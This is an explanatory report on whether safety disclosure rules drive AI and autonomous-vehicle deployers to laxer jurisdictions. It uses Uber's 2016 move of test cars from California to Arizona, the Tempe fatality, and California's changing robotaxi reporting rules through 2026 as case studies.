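# Do disclosure requirements drive AI deployers to less transparent jurisdictions?

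## What disclosure rules require and how firms can avoid them

A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to report information to the public or a regulator. It does not itself require meeting a safety standard. Governments require disclosure about car crashes, drug trials, factory pollution and the payments that oil companies make abroad. By 2026 some had extended these requirements to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators expect disclosure to make people aware of dangers and lead companies to adopt safer practices. However, a company that dislikes reporting may move the activity to a jurisdiction that requires less disclosure, where it can continue without those reports. This concern now extends to AI developers, which build systems, and AI deployers, which put them to use. For frontier models and robotaxis, the developer and deployer are often the same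 company.

American governments have tried nearly all the tools of regulation on workplace safety, so it shows how disclosure differs from the others. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) traces the sequence. Early factory laws set safety standards, such as shields on machinery, and inspectors enforced them. Workers' compensation, which Maryland adopted first in 1902, made employers pay into an insurance fund at rates that depended partly on their past injuries, so the premium worked as a tax on accidents. In 1983 a federal rule required employers to tell workers about the hazardous chemicals around them. This was a disclosure requirement, which employers met by supplying accurate data sheets, and it set no limit on exposure. Disclosure also differs from permits, which a company must obtain before it may start, and from liability, which makes a company pay damages after someone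 has been hurt.

Laws often combine these tools. For example, a state may require companies to report crashes as a condition of a permit to test cars on its roads. If a company then leaves, it may be avoiding the reports, the permit or the official who can revoke it. A reporting duty that comes with other duties is a bundled rule, and the effect of the reporting alone is hard to isolate.

A pure disclosure duty also puts unusual pressure on a company. Managers know whether they have complied with a safety standard, but under a disclosure rule, Fung, Graham and Weil point out, they must work out whether anyone minds what the reports contain from how customers, investors and neighbours behave, who are all free to do nothing. The cost of the rule therefore depends heavily on what a particular company has to report. American regulators have still used the approach widely. *An Unlikely Policy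 Innovation*, a chapter of the same book, counts 133 such rules over ten years.

### Where the activity happens, where the product is sold, which company it is

Whether a company can escape by moving depends on the reach of the rule, meaning the fact that makes the company subject to it.

A disclosure rule can apply based on where an activity takes place. Since 1986, American manufacturers have had to report their toxic releases for each factory and chemical. If a manufacturer closes a factory in Ohio and reopens it in Mexico, it no longer has to report that factory's releases in the United States.

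A disclosure rule can instead apply to products sold in a market, wherever they are made. Packaged food sold in the United States must carry a nutrition label, so a biscuit company can't avoid the rule by moving its ovens abroad, only by no longer selling to Americans.

A disclosure rule can instead attach to the company. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment* (Rauter, 2020) describes how European and Canadian oil, gas and mining companies must publish what they pay to foreign governments. This duty applies in every country where they operate.

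### What a company can do

Legislators hope firms will comply and improve, and some do. Before the first toxic release reports came out, executives at some large companies had already promised to cut releases by as much as 90 percent, apparently because they expected bad publicity.

A firm relocates when it moves an activity because of the rule, and withholds when it keeps a product out of one jurisdiction while offering it elsewhere. American beef is a rough analogy for withholding. When the European Community banned hormone-treated meat, the United States kept its own rules and went without an important export market (Vogel and Kagan 2002, *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, citing Sebastian Princen). Complying with that ban would have been expensive, but a seller would normally give up a large market over a reporting duty only if the duty were very unwelcome.

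A company can also reclassify, which means describing or arranging its activity so that it falls outside the definition that triggers reporting. Under European accounting law, for example, private companies typically must publish full accounts only if they exceed two of three limits: about 4 million euros in assets, 8 million euros in sales and 50 employees. *Uneven Regulation and Economic Reallocation* (Breuer and Breuer, 2022) cites several studies in which firms reduced or avoided their reporting duties without having to relocate, either by limiting their size to stay under the threshold or by switching to a legal form with lighter requirements.

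Firms can also redact the important parts of their filings, file late, or not file at all. These options are more attractive when nobody checks. For years the US Department of Labor reviewed only a small share of the financial reports that unions owed it and imposed modest penalties. Fung, Graham and Weil report that this led to a high rate of late and incomplete filings.

Finally, a company can stop the activity, or the part of it that looks worst when disclosed. According to research reviewed in *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), hospitals that must publish some of their safety results may discourage the admission of high-risk patients. Doing so improves the published figures but leaves the sickest patients with fewer places to go.

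Relocation is the most visible of these responses, which probably explains why it dominates the political argument. A reclassified firm disappears from the reports without moving, so a count of departures would miss it.

### When leaving pays

A simple decision rule shows which companies a place-based duty is likely to lose. Let *c* be the cost of filing the reports and *r* the loss that the company expects from what they reveal. Let *a* be the commercial advantage of the disclosing location over the best alternative without the duty, and *m* the cost of moving, with all four counted over the same period. The company leaves when

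*c* + *r* > *a* + *m*.

The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative size matters. In the first setting, the location is valuable (*a* = 10) and moving is fairly cheap (*m* = 2). In the second, one place is nearly as good as another (*a* = 1) and moving is cheaper (*m* = 1). Mobile testing might fit this second setting, as with the self-driving tests that Uber moved from San Francisco to Arizona. Filing always costs 1. The safe operator expects to lose 2 from its reports, and the risky operator expects to lose 15.

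| Operator and setting | *c* + *r* | *a* + *m* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, valuable location | 1 + 2 = 3 | 10 + 2 = 12 | stays |
| Risky, valuable location | 1 + 15 = 16 | 10 + 2 = 12 | leaves |
| Safe, mobile testing | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | leaves |
| Risky, mobile testing | 1 + 15 = 16 | 1 + 1 = 2 | leaves |

In the valuable location, the rule drives out the risky operator, whose reports the public most needed, and the remaining reports make the industry look safer than it is. Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even point, *r* = *a* + *m* − *c*, which is 11 in the valuable location and 1 in the mobile setting. A regulator gains little by simplifying the forms, because even cutting *c* to zero only raises the break-even point from 11 to 12, and the risky operator still leaves.

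The letter *r* covers proprietary costs as well as embarrassment over accidents. Breuer and Breuer stress these costs, which are the harm a company suffers when competitors, customers and suppliers learn its business from its filings. A very safe company with valuable technical secrets can have a high *r*, so a departure does not prove that the company had something dangerous to hide. For other companies *r* may be close to zero or even negative. Some economists argue that firms with good records will publish them voluntarily, and that customers will assume the worst of any firm that stays silent. If customers did so, leaving would be a damaging admission, and the company would have to add that damage to *m*. *Full Disclosure* doubts that customers reason this way reliably, because information is expensive to produce and hard to absorb, and people often ignore facts about risk even when they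 have them.

If the duty follows the company, it pays *c* + *r* whether it stays or leaves. These terms cancel, so it leaves only if 0 > *a* + *m*, which is impossible when its current location has any advantage and moving costs anything. The risky operator in the mobile setting, which gained 14 by leaving under the place-based rule, would now pay 2 to move and save nothing.

That result covers only moving the activity. The company might still move its headquarters, if the rule applies based on headquarters location, or lose the business to a competitor the rule does not cover. Rauter found that oil and mining companies subject to the disclosure duty cut new investment by 28 percent relative to competitors without it. If the rule instead applies to companies selling in a particular market, a company withholds its product when *c* + *r* exceeds the profit from selling there. If that profit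 were 50, again an invented figure, even the risky operator would file its reports and keep selling.

### Race to the bottom or California effect

Governments can see these incentives too, and scholars disagree about how they respond. In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions weaken their rules one after another to keep or attract business. The idea comes from American corporate law, where a company could take its charter from any state and operate in all of them. States relaxed their charter rules to attract the fees, and Delaware became the most successful. John Fowler, an accounting scholar whom Breuer and Breuer quote, predicted that poor financial reporting would similarly drive out good in Europe. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe a milder version called regulatory chill, in which governments keep their existing standards but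 become reluctant to raise them.

The pollution haven hypothesis applies this reasoning to polluting industries, which would move to countries with weak environmental rules. It is easy to confuse with the more modest claim that stricter rules push some production abroad. The modest claim can be true even if most heavy industry stays in rich countries with strict rules for their capital, skills and customers.

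Most of the evidence fits the modest claim better. Vogel and Kagan reviewed the literature up to 2002 and concluded that environmental rules had had little effect on where firms located, partly because compliance cost most firms little. An OECD working paper, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?*, links stricter policy to a comparative disadvantage in polluting industries but finds that trade liberalisation has a notably larger effect. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, looked at South Asia's trade with rich countries, where one would expect to find havens if they existed anywhere. Polluting exports had grown in some categories, but the apparent pattern weakened when they tested it with industry-level data. They attribute much of the variation to how easily industries can move. Cement and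 steel plants are tied to infrastructure and local demand, some chemical production moves more easily, and scholars generally regard technology and finance companies as highly mobile. Technology and finance companies have a low *a* and a low *m* in the decision rule, so reassuring results from steel may not apply to software.

Breuer and Breuer study transparency rules rather than pollution rules, so their work is much closer to the subject, and their results are less reassuring. Using European data from 2000 to 2015, they found that industries with a larger share of firms subject to full reporting had less employment, investment and production, while industries whose suppliers or customers had to report had more. They roughly calculate that Germany gained and France lost, and warn that such gains tempt governments to lower their standards. But they measured where activity shrank and grew,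 which can change without any firm relocating. A French firm, for example, can lose sales to a German rival that has read its accounts. The shift was also strongest among firms in the same country and industry. This harm from disclosure is real, but it comes from competitors reading the reports rather than from firms relocating.

The rival prediction is the California effect, a term from the political scientist David Vogel. A firm that wants to sell in a large, strict market must meet that market's standard. Having paid to redesign the product, it often finds one version cheaper to make than two, so it adopts the strict standard everywhere. It may then lobby for the same standard at home, where the change would burden local rivals who never had to adapt. Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make this likely:

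- the rule governs the product and not the way a factory makes it;
- the strict market is large relative to the exporter's own;
- compliance costs little compared with access to that market;
- the exporter's main customers are in places with clearly stricter rules.

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who calls a similar influence of European Union law the "Brussels effect", argues that capital can move away from a rule but consumers cannot, and that firms follow one standard worldwide only where splitting their production or conduct between markets is impractical or too expensive (Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*).

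Cars are the standard example, and the evidence for them is decent. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries which exported cars and parts to markets with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) found a race to the top in environmental policy across 24 countries between 1970 and 2005. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined industry spending on pollution control in general across American states and found at best a minor role for California. This is roughly what we would expect from the first condition, since much of this spending goes on factories rather than products, and buyers can't tell steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made in a clean one.

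Reporting duties fit the California effect poorly. A company can file accident reports in one state and not in the next at almost no extra cost, so economies of scale give it little reason to report everywhere. But once one large market makes a company publish its test results, regulators and customers in other markets can read them too. A reporting rule could therefore inform people worldwide even if no other government copies it, provided that the reports are public and the company does not withhold its product from the market with the rule.

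### How to tell that disclosure caused a move

Companies also move for cheaper labour, better weather and friendlier governors, and they often give whichever reasons suit them. Attributing a move to disclosure requirements should therefore take several pieces of consistent evidence.

The first test of whether a disclosure duty made a company leave is timing, but it is a weak test. The company should have left after legislators announced or adopted the duty, and it should not have been preparing to leave already. However, governments tend to tighten rules when an industry is growing or in trouble, as Saleem and Gozgor note for pollution, so a change in activity just after a new rule may have the same cause as the rule.

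Difference-in-differences helps with that by comparing the change in a group subject to a new rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a state adopts a reporting duty and the number of test cars on its roads falls from 100 to 80, while in a similar state without the duty it falls from 100 to 90. The estimated effect of the duty is (80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10, or ten of the twenty lost cars. This estimate is right only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the duty, which researchers usually check by comparing their trends in the years before the rule.

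Relocation also complicates the method, because the companies may have moved into the comparison group. Suppose each state would have kept 100 cars without the duty, and the duty moves ten of them across the border. The counts become 90 and 110, so the estimate is −20, twice the number that moved. Breuer and Breuer deal with a related problem by estimating a rule's effect on the regulated industry separately from its effect on industries that trade with it. With only two states to compare, researchers have to trace the individual companies.

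The reporting duty must also end when the company moves. If it follows the company, or applies to a product the company still sells in the same market, avoiding the duty cannot explain the move, even if the chief executive says it does. No other rule in the same law should explain the move equally well. A permit requirement, a tax or the threat of a shutdown is a serious rival explanation, so the clearest cases are those in which only the reporting duty changed.

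### What counts as better safety information

Counting the companies that leave is not enough to judge how much useful information a disclosure rule produces. Four properties of the rule also matter.

Coverage is the share of relevant companies and events that the reports include. Early toxic release reporting left out power plants and mines, which release large amounts of toxic chemicals. Relocation and reclassification both reduce coverage.

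The reports could be inaccurate because factories could choose among methods of estimating their releases. Some reported sudden drops after changing methods, without a matching drop in pollution. Nobody audited the figures systematically, although the nominal penalty for failing to disclose was $25,000 per violation.

Timeliness is whether the reports arrive while somebody can still act on them. Some arrive months or years after the risk has changed.

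Use means that people actually act on the information, and many disclosure rules fail at this stage. Weil and colleagues describe a cycle in which people must notice the information, understand it and change what they choose, and the company must then notice that change and reduce the risk. The cycle can also lead people to worse choices. *Full Disclosure* gives the hypothetical example of shoppers who read the new labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat.

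Safety is a separate outcome and needs its own measurement. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, where diners can see it before they sit down. County inspectors determine the grade. Early studies found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue while those with a C lost it, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

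## Uber's self-driving tests move from San Francisco to Arizona

On 14 December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Eight days later, the cars were on trucks to Arizona. Uber had refused a California permit that would have made its failures public, and Arizona required no reports. Fifteen months after the move, one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian there. The move resembles what critics of disclosure rules fear, but Uber had been testing in Arizona before the dispute, and it accepted the California permit eleven weeks after leaving.

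### The permit Uber refused

California had required a permit for self-driving tests since 2014. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints the rules, which set a fee of $150 for up to ten cars and $50 for up to ten more, so Uber could have covered its sixteen cars for $200.

Permit holders had to report any crash that caused injury or property damage within ten days. They also had to record every disengagement, meaning any time the system failed or the driver had to take over for safety, and send the state a yearly summary with the miles driven. Thanawala (2016) pointed out in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* that all of this was public, so operating without a permit arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, had a permit and had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010.

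The permit combined disclosure with other requirements. Companies had to have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, use trained test drivers with good records, and have already tested under controlled conditions. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the permits, could suspend or revoke one if it found that the testing put the public at unreasonable risk.

Uber knew about the permit requirement well before the launch. The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months* describes an exchange that began in September 2016, when DMV lawyer Brian Soublet asked about a video of what looked like a self-driving Uber. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, replied that a person had been driving. According to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*, Soublet told Levandowski the day before the launch that the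 cars should not be on the road without a permit.

Uber argued that its cars were not legally autonomous. California's definition covered cars capable of driving without a person's active control or monitoring. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that Uber's cars could not do this and worked like Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needed no permit. He denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

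Uber's attempt at reclassification was unconvincing. California's rules required every test car to have a driver who was either in control or actively monitoring it. If needing a monitor put a car outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle, the rules would have covered almost none of the tests the DMV wrote them for. Twenty other companies had accepted the permit.

The cars also drew attention for running red lights, which Uber blamed on its human drivers. Two months later, *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017) relayed evidence from internal documents and two employees that the mapping software was at fault.

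On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all sixteen cars, on the grounds that Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. It invited Uber to apply for a permit and, KQED reported, offered to speed up the application, but Uber declined.

### What Arizona and Pennsylvania asked for

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, was already courting Uber on Twitter. The cars left the next day. *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) quotes Ducey's welcome: "California may not want you, but we do."

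Ducey asked little of Uber in return. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Companies did not have to apply, report crashes or count disengagements. The local broadcaster 12 News found that the governor's oversight committee met once. NTSB investigators learned that neither the committee nor the two state departments they asked had collected any safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

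Pennsylvania was no stricter at the time. Uber had been running self-driving cars in Pittsburgh since September 2016 with no duty to release crash information, and the state published its first testing guidance only in July 2018. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced that guidance.

The Phoenix area soon became Uber's main testing ground, with 400 employees and more than 150 cars. Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a repost of New York Times reporting, quotes a company document listing the "favorable regulatory environment" and the weather as reasons.

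### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The car was driving itself, and its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But Uber's software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, so its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

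The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and to rely on the test driver instead. The test driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two employees to one in the autumn of 2017. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

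The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the driver failing to watch the road and the self-driving system while distracted by the phone. It also blamed Uber because the company did not adequately assess safety risks, supervise its drivers effectively or have measures against the complacency that automation produces. It attributed these failures to Uber's safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

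The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and that a group of experts evaluate each application. Such a permit system would go well beyond disclosure. The NTSB also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them, which is closer to a disclosure requirement. Only 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held California testing permits. By November 2019, when the NTSB adopted its report, Arizona had not changed its testing requirements.

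### What Uber had not had to report

Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber, 25 times from behind and 8 times in a sideswipe. One Uber struck a bent bollard in a bicycle lane, and another struck a parked car after the driver swerved away from oncoming traffic. In the remaining two incidents, passing pedestrians vandalised stationary cars.

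Neither Arizona nor Pennsylvania required Uber to report crashes on the state's roads. California's ten-day reporting rule covered crashes there, but Uber accepted it only when it took a permit in March 2017. The NTSB does not break down the 37 crashes by location, and Uber also tested in Toronto, so it is unclear from the report how many California's rule covered. The number was probably small, since Uber's California permit initially covered just two cars.

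Disengagement figures, which show how often drivers have to take over, would have been more revealing than a list of mostly minor collisions. In early March 2017, Uber's drivers in Arizona had to take over about once per mile, according to a leaked report in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. A year later, Uber was still struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per takeover, while Waymo averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. Waymo's figure came from its reports to California and Uber's from internal documents, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because companies decide when their systems disengage. The NTSB notes a criticism that this could tempt a company to keep a struggling system engaged for longer.

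Uber did eventually file a disengagement report in California. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, counted 70,165 disengagements in 26,899 miles, or 2.6 per mile. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. Arizona received no report on those roughly 560,000 miles, about twenty times the distance Uber reported to California, though people may have driven some of the laps manually.

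The report also came too late. Under the 2014 rules, a company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to 30 November of the following year. Uber got its permit in March 2017, so its first report was due in January 2019, nearly ten months after Herzberg died. If Uber had taken the permit less than three months earlier, in December 2016, the report would have been due a year earlier, on 1 January 2018, eleven weeks before the crash.

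### Whether a California permit would have prevented the crash

California's rules might not have prevented the Arizona crash. They allowed a single test driver and did not require Uber to keep the Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber had held a California permit for a year when the crash happened, and its safety culture was still poor. The NTSB found no comprehensive studies of whether any state's testing rules improved safety.

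More information might not have helped in Arizona either, because some was already public. BuzzFeed News published the takeover rate in March 2017, and an Uber car flipped onto its side in Tempe the same month, although police found that Uber was not at fault. Morris (2018) criticised Arizona officials for not acting on the warning signs in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*. Disclosure only helps if someone is willing to act on it, and Arizona's government was promoting the tests.

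California had an official who could refuse Uber permission to test. After the crash, Uber let its permit lapse, and the DMV told it that any new application would have to address the investigations, as the Associated Press's *Uber gives up autonomous vehicle testing rights in Calif* (2018) reported. Uber later got a new permit after it documented changes to its safety programme. Arizona's governor also suspended Uber's testing, but not until eight days after Herzberg's death.

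### Was Uber avoiding disclosure?

There is a good case that disclosure requirements drove Uber's move. The fee was trivial, Uber could easily afford $5 million of insurance, and the DMV had offered to hurry the paperwork. The reports were a more serious problem, because Uber's cars performed far worse than Waymo's and the company had just given a false account of the red lights. Legal experts who spoke to The Drive guessed that Uber wanted to avoid disengagement reports. California's reporting duty covered only driving on the state's roads, and Uber could cheaply truck its sixteen cars elsewhere. Under the earlier decision rule, Uber looked like the risky operator with mobile testing.

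Disclosure rules may not have driven Uber to Arizona, because it was planning tests there before the dispute in San Francisco. An Uber executive told Ducey's office in August 2016, four months before the dispute, that tests would begin that weekend, according to emails that 12 News obtained. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that Uber declined to say whether it had already planned to send the Volvos there. The cars also could not legally stay on California's roads once the DMV had revoked their registrations. Uber could have fixed that by taking the permit, but it refused the whole permit, not just the reporting duties. Levandowski told the DMV, in an email that Gizmodo quotes, that a permit would reinforce the "misperception" that Uber's cars were autonomous vehicles. He had an obvious interest in giving a reason other than secrecy, but the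 legal experts were only guessing at Uber's motives.

Uber's return to California is harder to interpret. On 8 March 2017 it accepted the permit it had refused in December, including its reporting requirements, and then tested in both states. A company determined to keep its record secret would not have accepted those requirements. However, Fortune (2017) reported that the permit covered two cars while the sixteen from December stayed in Arizona, so Uber could test in its home state and disclose only a small share of its driving.

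Waymo's behaviour is probably the best evidence that Arizona had other attractions. It had been testing there since April 2016 and moved most of its fleet there in 2017 to prepare a commercial taxi service, according to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Waymo kept reporting in California and advertised the results, announcing one disengagement per 11,017 miles in its fourth annual report (Waymo, 2019). It therefore had little reason to go to Arizona to avoid such reports.

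The permit dispute very likely explains why those sixteen cars left when they did, and the reporting duties were probably part of what Uber disliked about the permit. The evidence does not show that Uber would have left over the reports alone, and Arizona would probably have become a major testing site even without the dispute. Arizona required neither Uber nor Waymo to report the miles they drove there, so the effect on public information was the same for both companies, whatever their motives.

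## Robotaxis in California and Texas

Uber could truck its test cars to Arizona because a company can test on almost any road. A taxi service is harder to move because it has to operate where its passengers are. Waymo built its largest robotaxi business in California despite the state's heavy reporting requirements. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Texas, which required very little, but a federal order still required it to report crashes.

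### What California's disengagement reports showed

Until April 2026, companies testing autonomous vehicles in California had to report their disengagements (technical failures and takeovers for safety) every year. In cars without a driver, these included any deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public, according to *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing.

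The reports gave the public a good idea of who was testing and how much. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Cars with nobody at the wheel covered nearly half of those miles. MOVEMNT's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* gives a headline figure of 4 million for 2024.

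The reports were much less useful for comparing how well different companies' cars drove. Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles on freeways and once every 100 miles in city traffic. The company that drives a larger share of its miles on freeways would report fewer takeovers per mile. These figures are invented, but the type of road does affect takeover rates in practice.

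| Company | Freeway miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly freeways | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 526 |
| B, mostly city | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 + 90 = 91 | 110 |
| A, after moving its city tests to another state | 9,000 | 0 | 9 | 1,000 |

Company A looks almost five times as good as Company B only because it chose easier roads. When Company A moves its city tests out of California, its California figure nearly doubles even though its software hasn't improved, and the public no longer gets reports on its hardest driving.

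Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the California DMV, called such comparisons "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Smith said that a company wanting to look good could log plenty of easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere, or register and never test at all. Smith was describing an incentive and did not name a company that had done this. Counting permits would not detect this form of relocation, because the company would still be in California and filing reports.

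### Commercial rides fell outside the reports

California's 2018 rules, the first to allow cars without a driver, required companies to send the DMV crash and disengagement reports for cars they were testing, but not for cars on a deployment permit. Companies needed that permit before they could charge passengers, so the duty to report ended just as many more people began to ride in the cars. A company could stop reporting by advancing from testing to deployment, without leaving California or misdescribing anything. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

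The public lost little information about crashes because of the gap, since companies still sent crash reports to the DMV and federal regulators had also required crash reports since 2021. But there was no similar backup for other failures, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic and stayed there. The DMV learned of these stops only from social media and the news. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority had to rely on 911 calls to document them, and found that some lasted hours. It warned that the reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total, since many happened late at night when few people were around.

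Another weakness was that California's DMV had only two formal options, suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors, won approval to expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, and one had collided with a fire engine. Rather than use either option, the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

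On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, which would have left only the collision that the other driver caused.

Cruise reported the crash to regulators but allegedly left out the part for which its own car was responsible, so counting crash reports would not have revealed the problem. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a driver, and in February 2025 it announced that its passenger service would not return. The DMV could punish an incomplete account this severely because it also controlled the permit. A regulator that only collects reports would have needed some other penalty.

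### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the DMV dropped disengagement reports. Companies must now report:

- **Immobilizations**, when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until a person at the scene or a remote driver moves it. The company must say how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.
- **Braking events**, when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This applies on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, and the company must say what kind of object made the car brake.
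- **System failures**, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Total miles driven.**

Companies must report crashes and all of these except braking events in commercial service as well as testing, which closes the 2018 gap. They file monthly or quarterly, a large improvement on the old yearly schedule, under which Uber's first report came only after the Tempe crash. They must also keep sending California crash reports in the federal format even if the federal government abolishes its own requirement.

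Hard braking is worth tracking because other drivers often rear-end self-driving cars. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Federal investigators investigated Cruise's braking in 2023 after several such collisions, and closed the case after Cruise recalled its software to fix the problem.

The system failure measure is more doubtful. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that stakeholders had asked for it to replace disengagement reports, to avoid reporting routine events unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed that disengagement reports had offered no meaningful insight into safety. It describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is a little unfair because the old definition covered only technical failures and takeovers needed for safety.

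The new definition could therefore miss cases where a test driver takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist's path while every component is working as designed. The old rule plainly covered these cases, but the new one covers them only if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction, and the company decides that first. Uber's software in Tempe misjudged Elaine Herzberg without breaking down in the ordinary sense. The new definition does include degraded performance, so the DMV could read it broadly enough to cover such misjudgements.

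### Who stayed in California

Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in California and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). By September 2025 it was providing over a million trips a month there. Federal crash reports also suggest that the industry drives most in California. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in any other state.

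The earlier decision rule explains Waymo's choice fairly well. A taxi company's advantage from being in California (*a*) includes fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which it cannot earn by operating in Phoenix. Waymo's expected loss from disclosure (*r*) was low because its disengagement figures were good enough to advertise. Its example is therefore weak evidence of how a company with a poor record would behave.

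California has since become more demanding. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, hours or types of road without taking away its permit. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone, despite corrective measures after similar incidents in May. Another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break.

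California's order applied only in that state, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market where it had used them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance". This is the opposite of what a race to the bottom would predict, although the pause was only weeks old in early December and followed a safety restriction rather than a reporting requirement. Waymo probably extended the pause to more lenient states because a software fault would affect its cars there too.

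The number of testing permits looks worse for California. The number of companies permitted to test with a driver fell from a peak of 58 to 36 by June 2026. Industry consolidation explains this better than reporting duties do. The duty to report disengagements was already in force when the number climbed to 58, and it changed little as the number fell. Total test miles more than doubled in the latest year with figures, so fewer companies were doing far more driving. The fall has also partly reversed, since California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists only 30 companies in March 2025. MOVEMNT's list from around the same time adds one name, Cruise, which had just closed its robotaxi business.

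This evidence is inconclusive. A difference-in-differences comparison would require the number of companies testing in Arizona or Texas over the same years, but those states issued no permits to count. Permits are also a poor measure of activity, since a company can hold one for years without testing on the road.

If California's rules pushed any company out, it was most likely Pony.ai. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The company reported the crash, and the DMV quickly suspended its permit. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors had made the software miscalculate the car's position and shut down. Pony.ai fixed the code and recalled the three affected vehicles. California let it return in late 2022 with a safety driver, suspended it again over safety violations involving its test drivers, and then reinstated it. The company later moved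 out of California and now operates in China.

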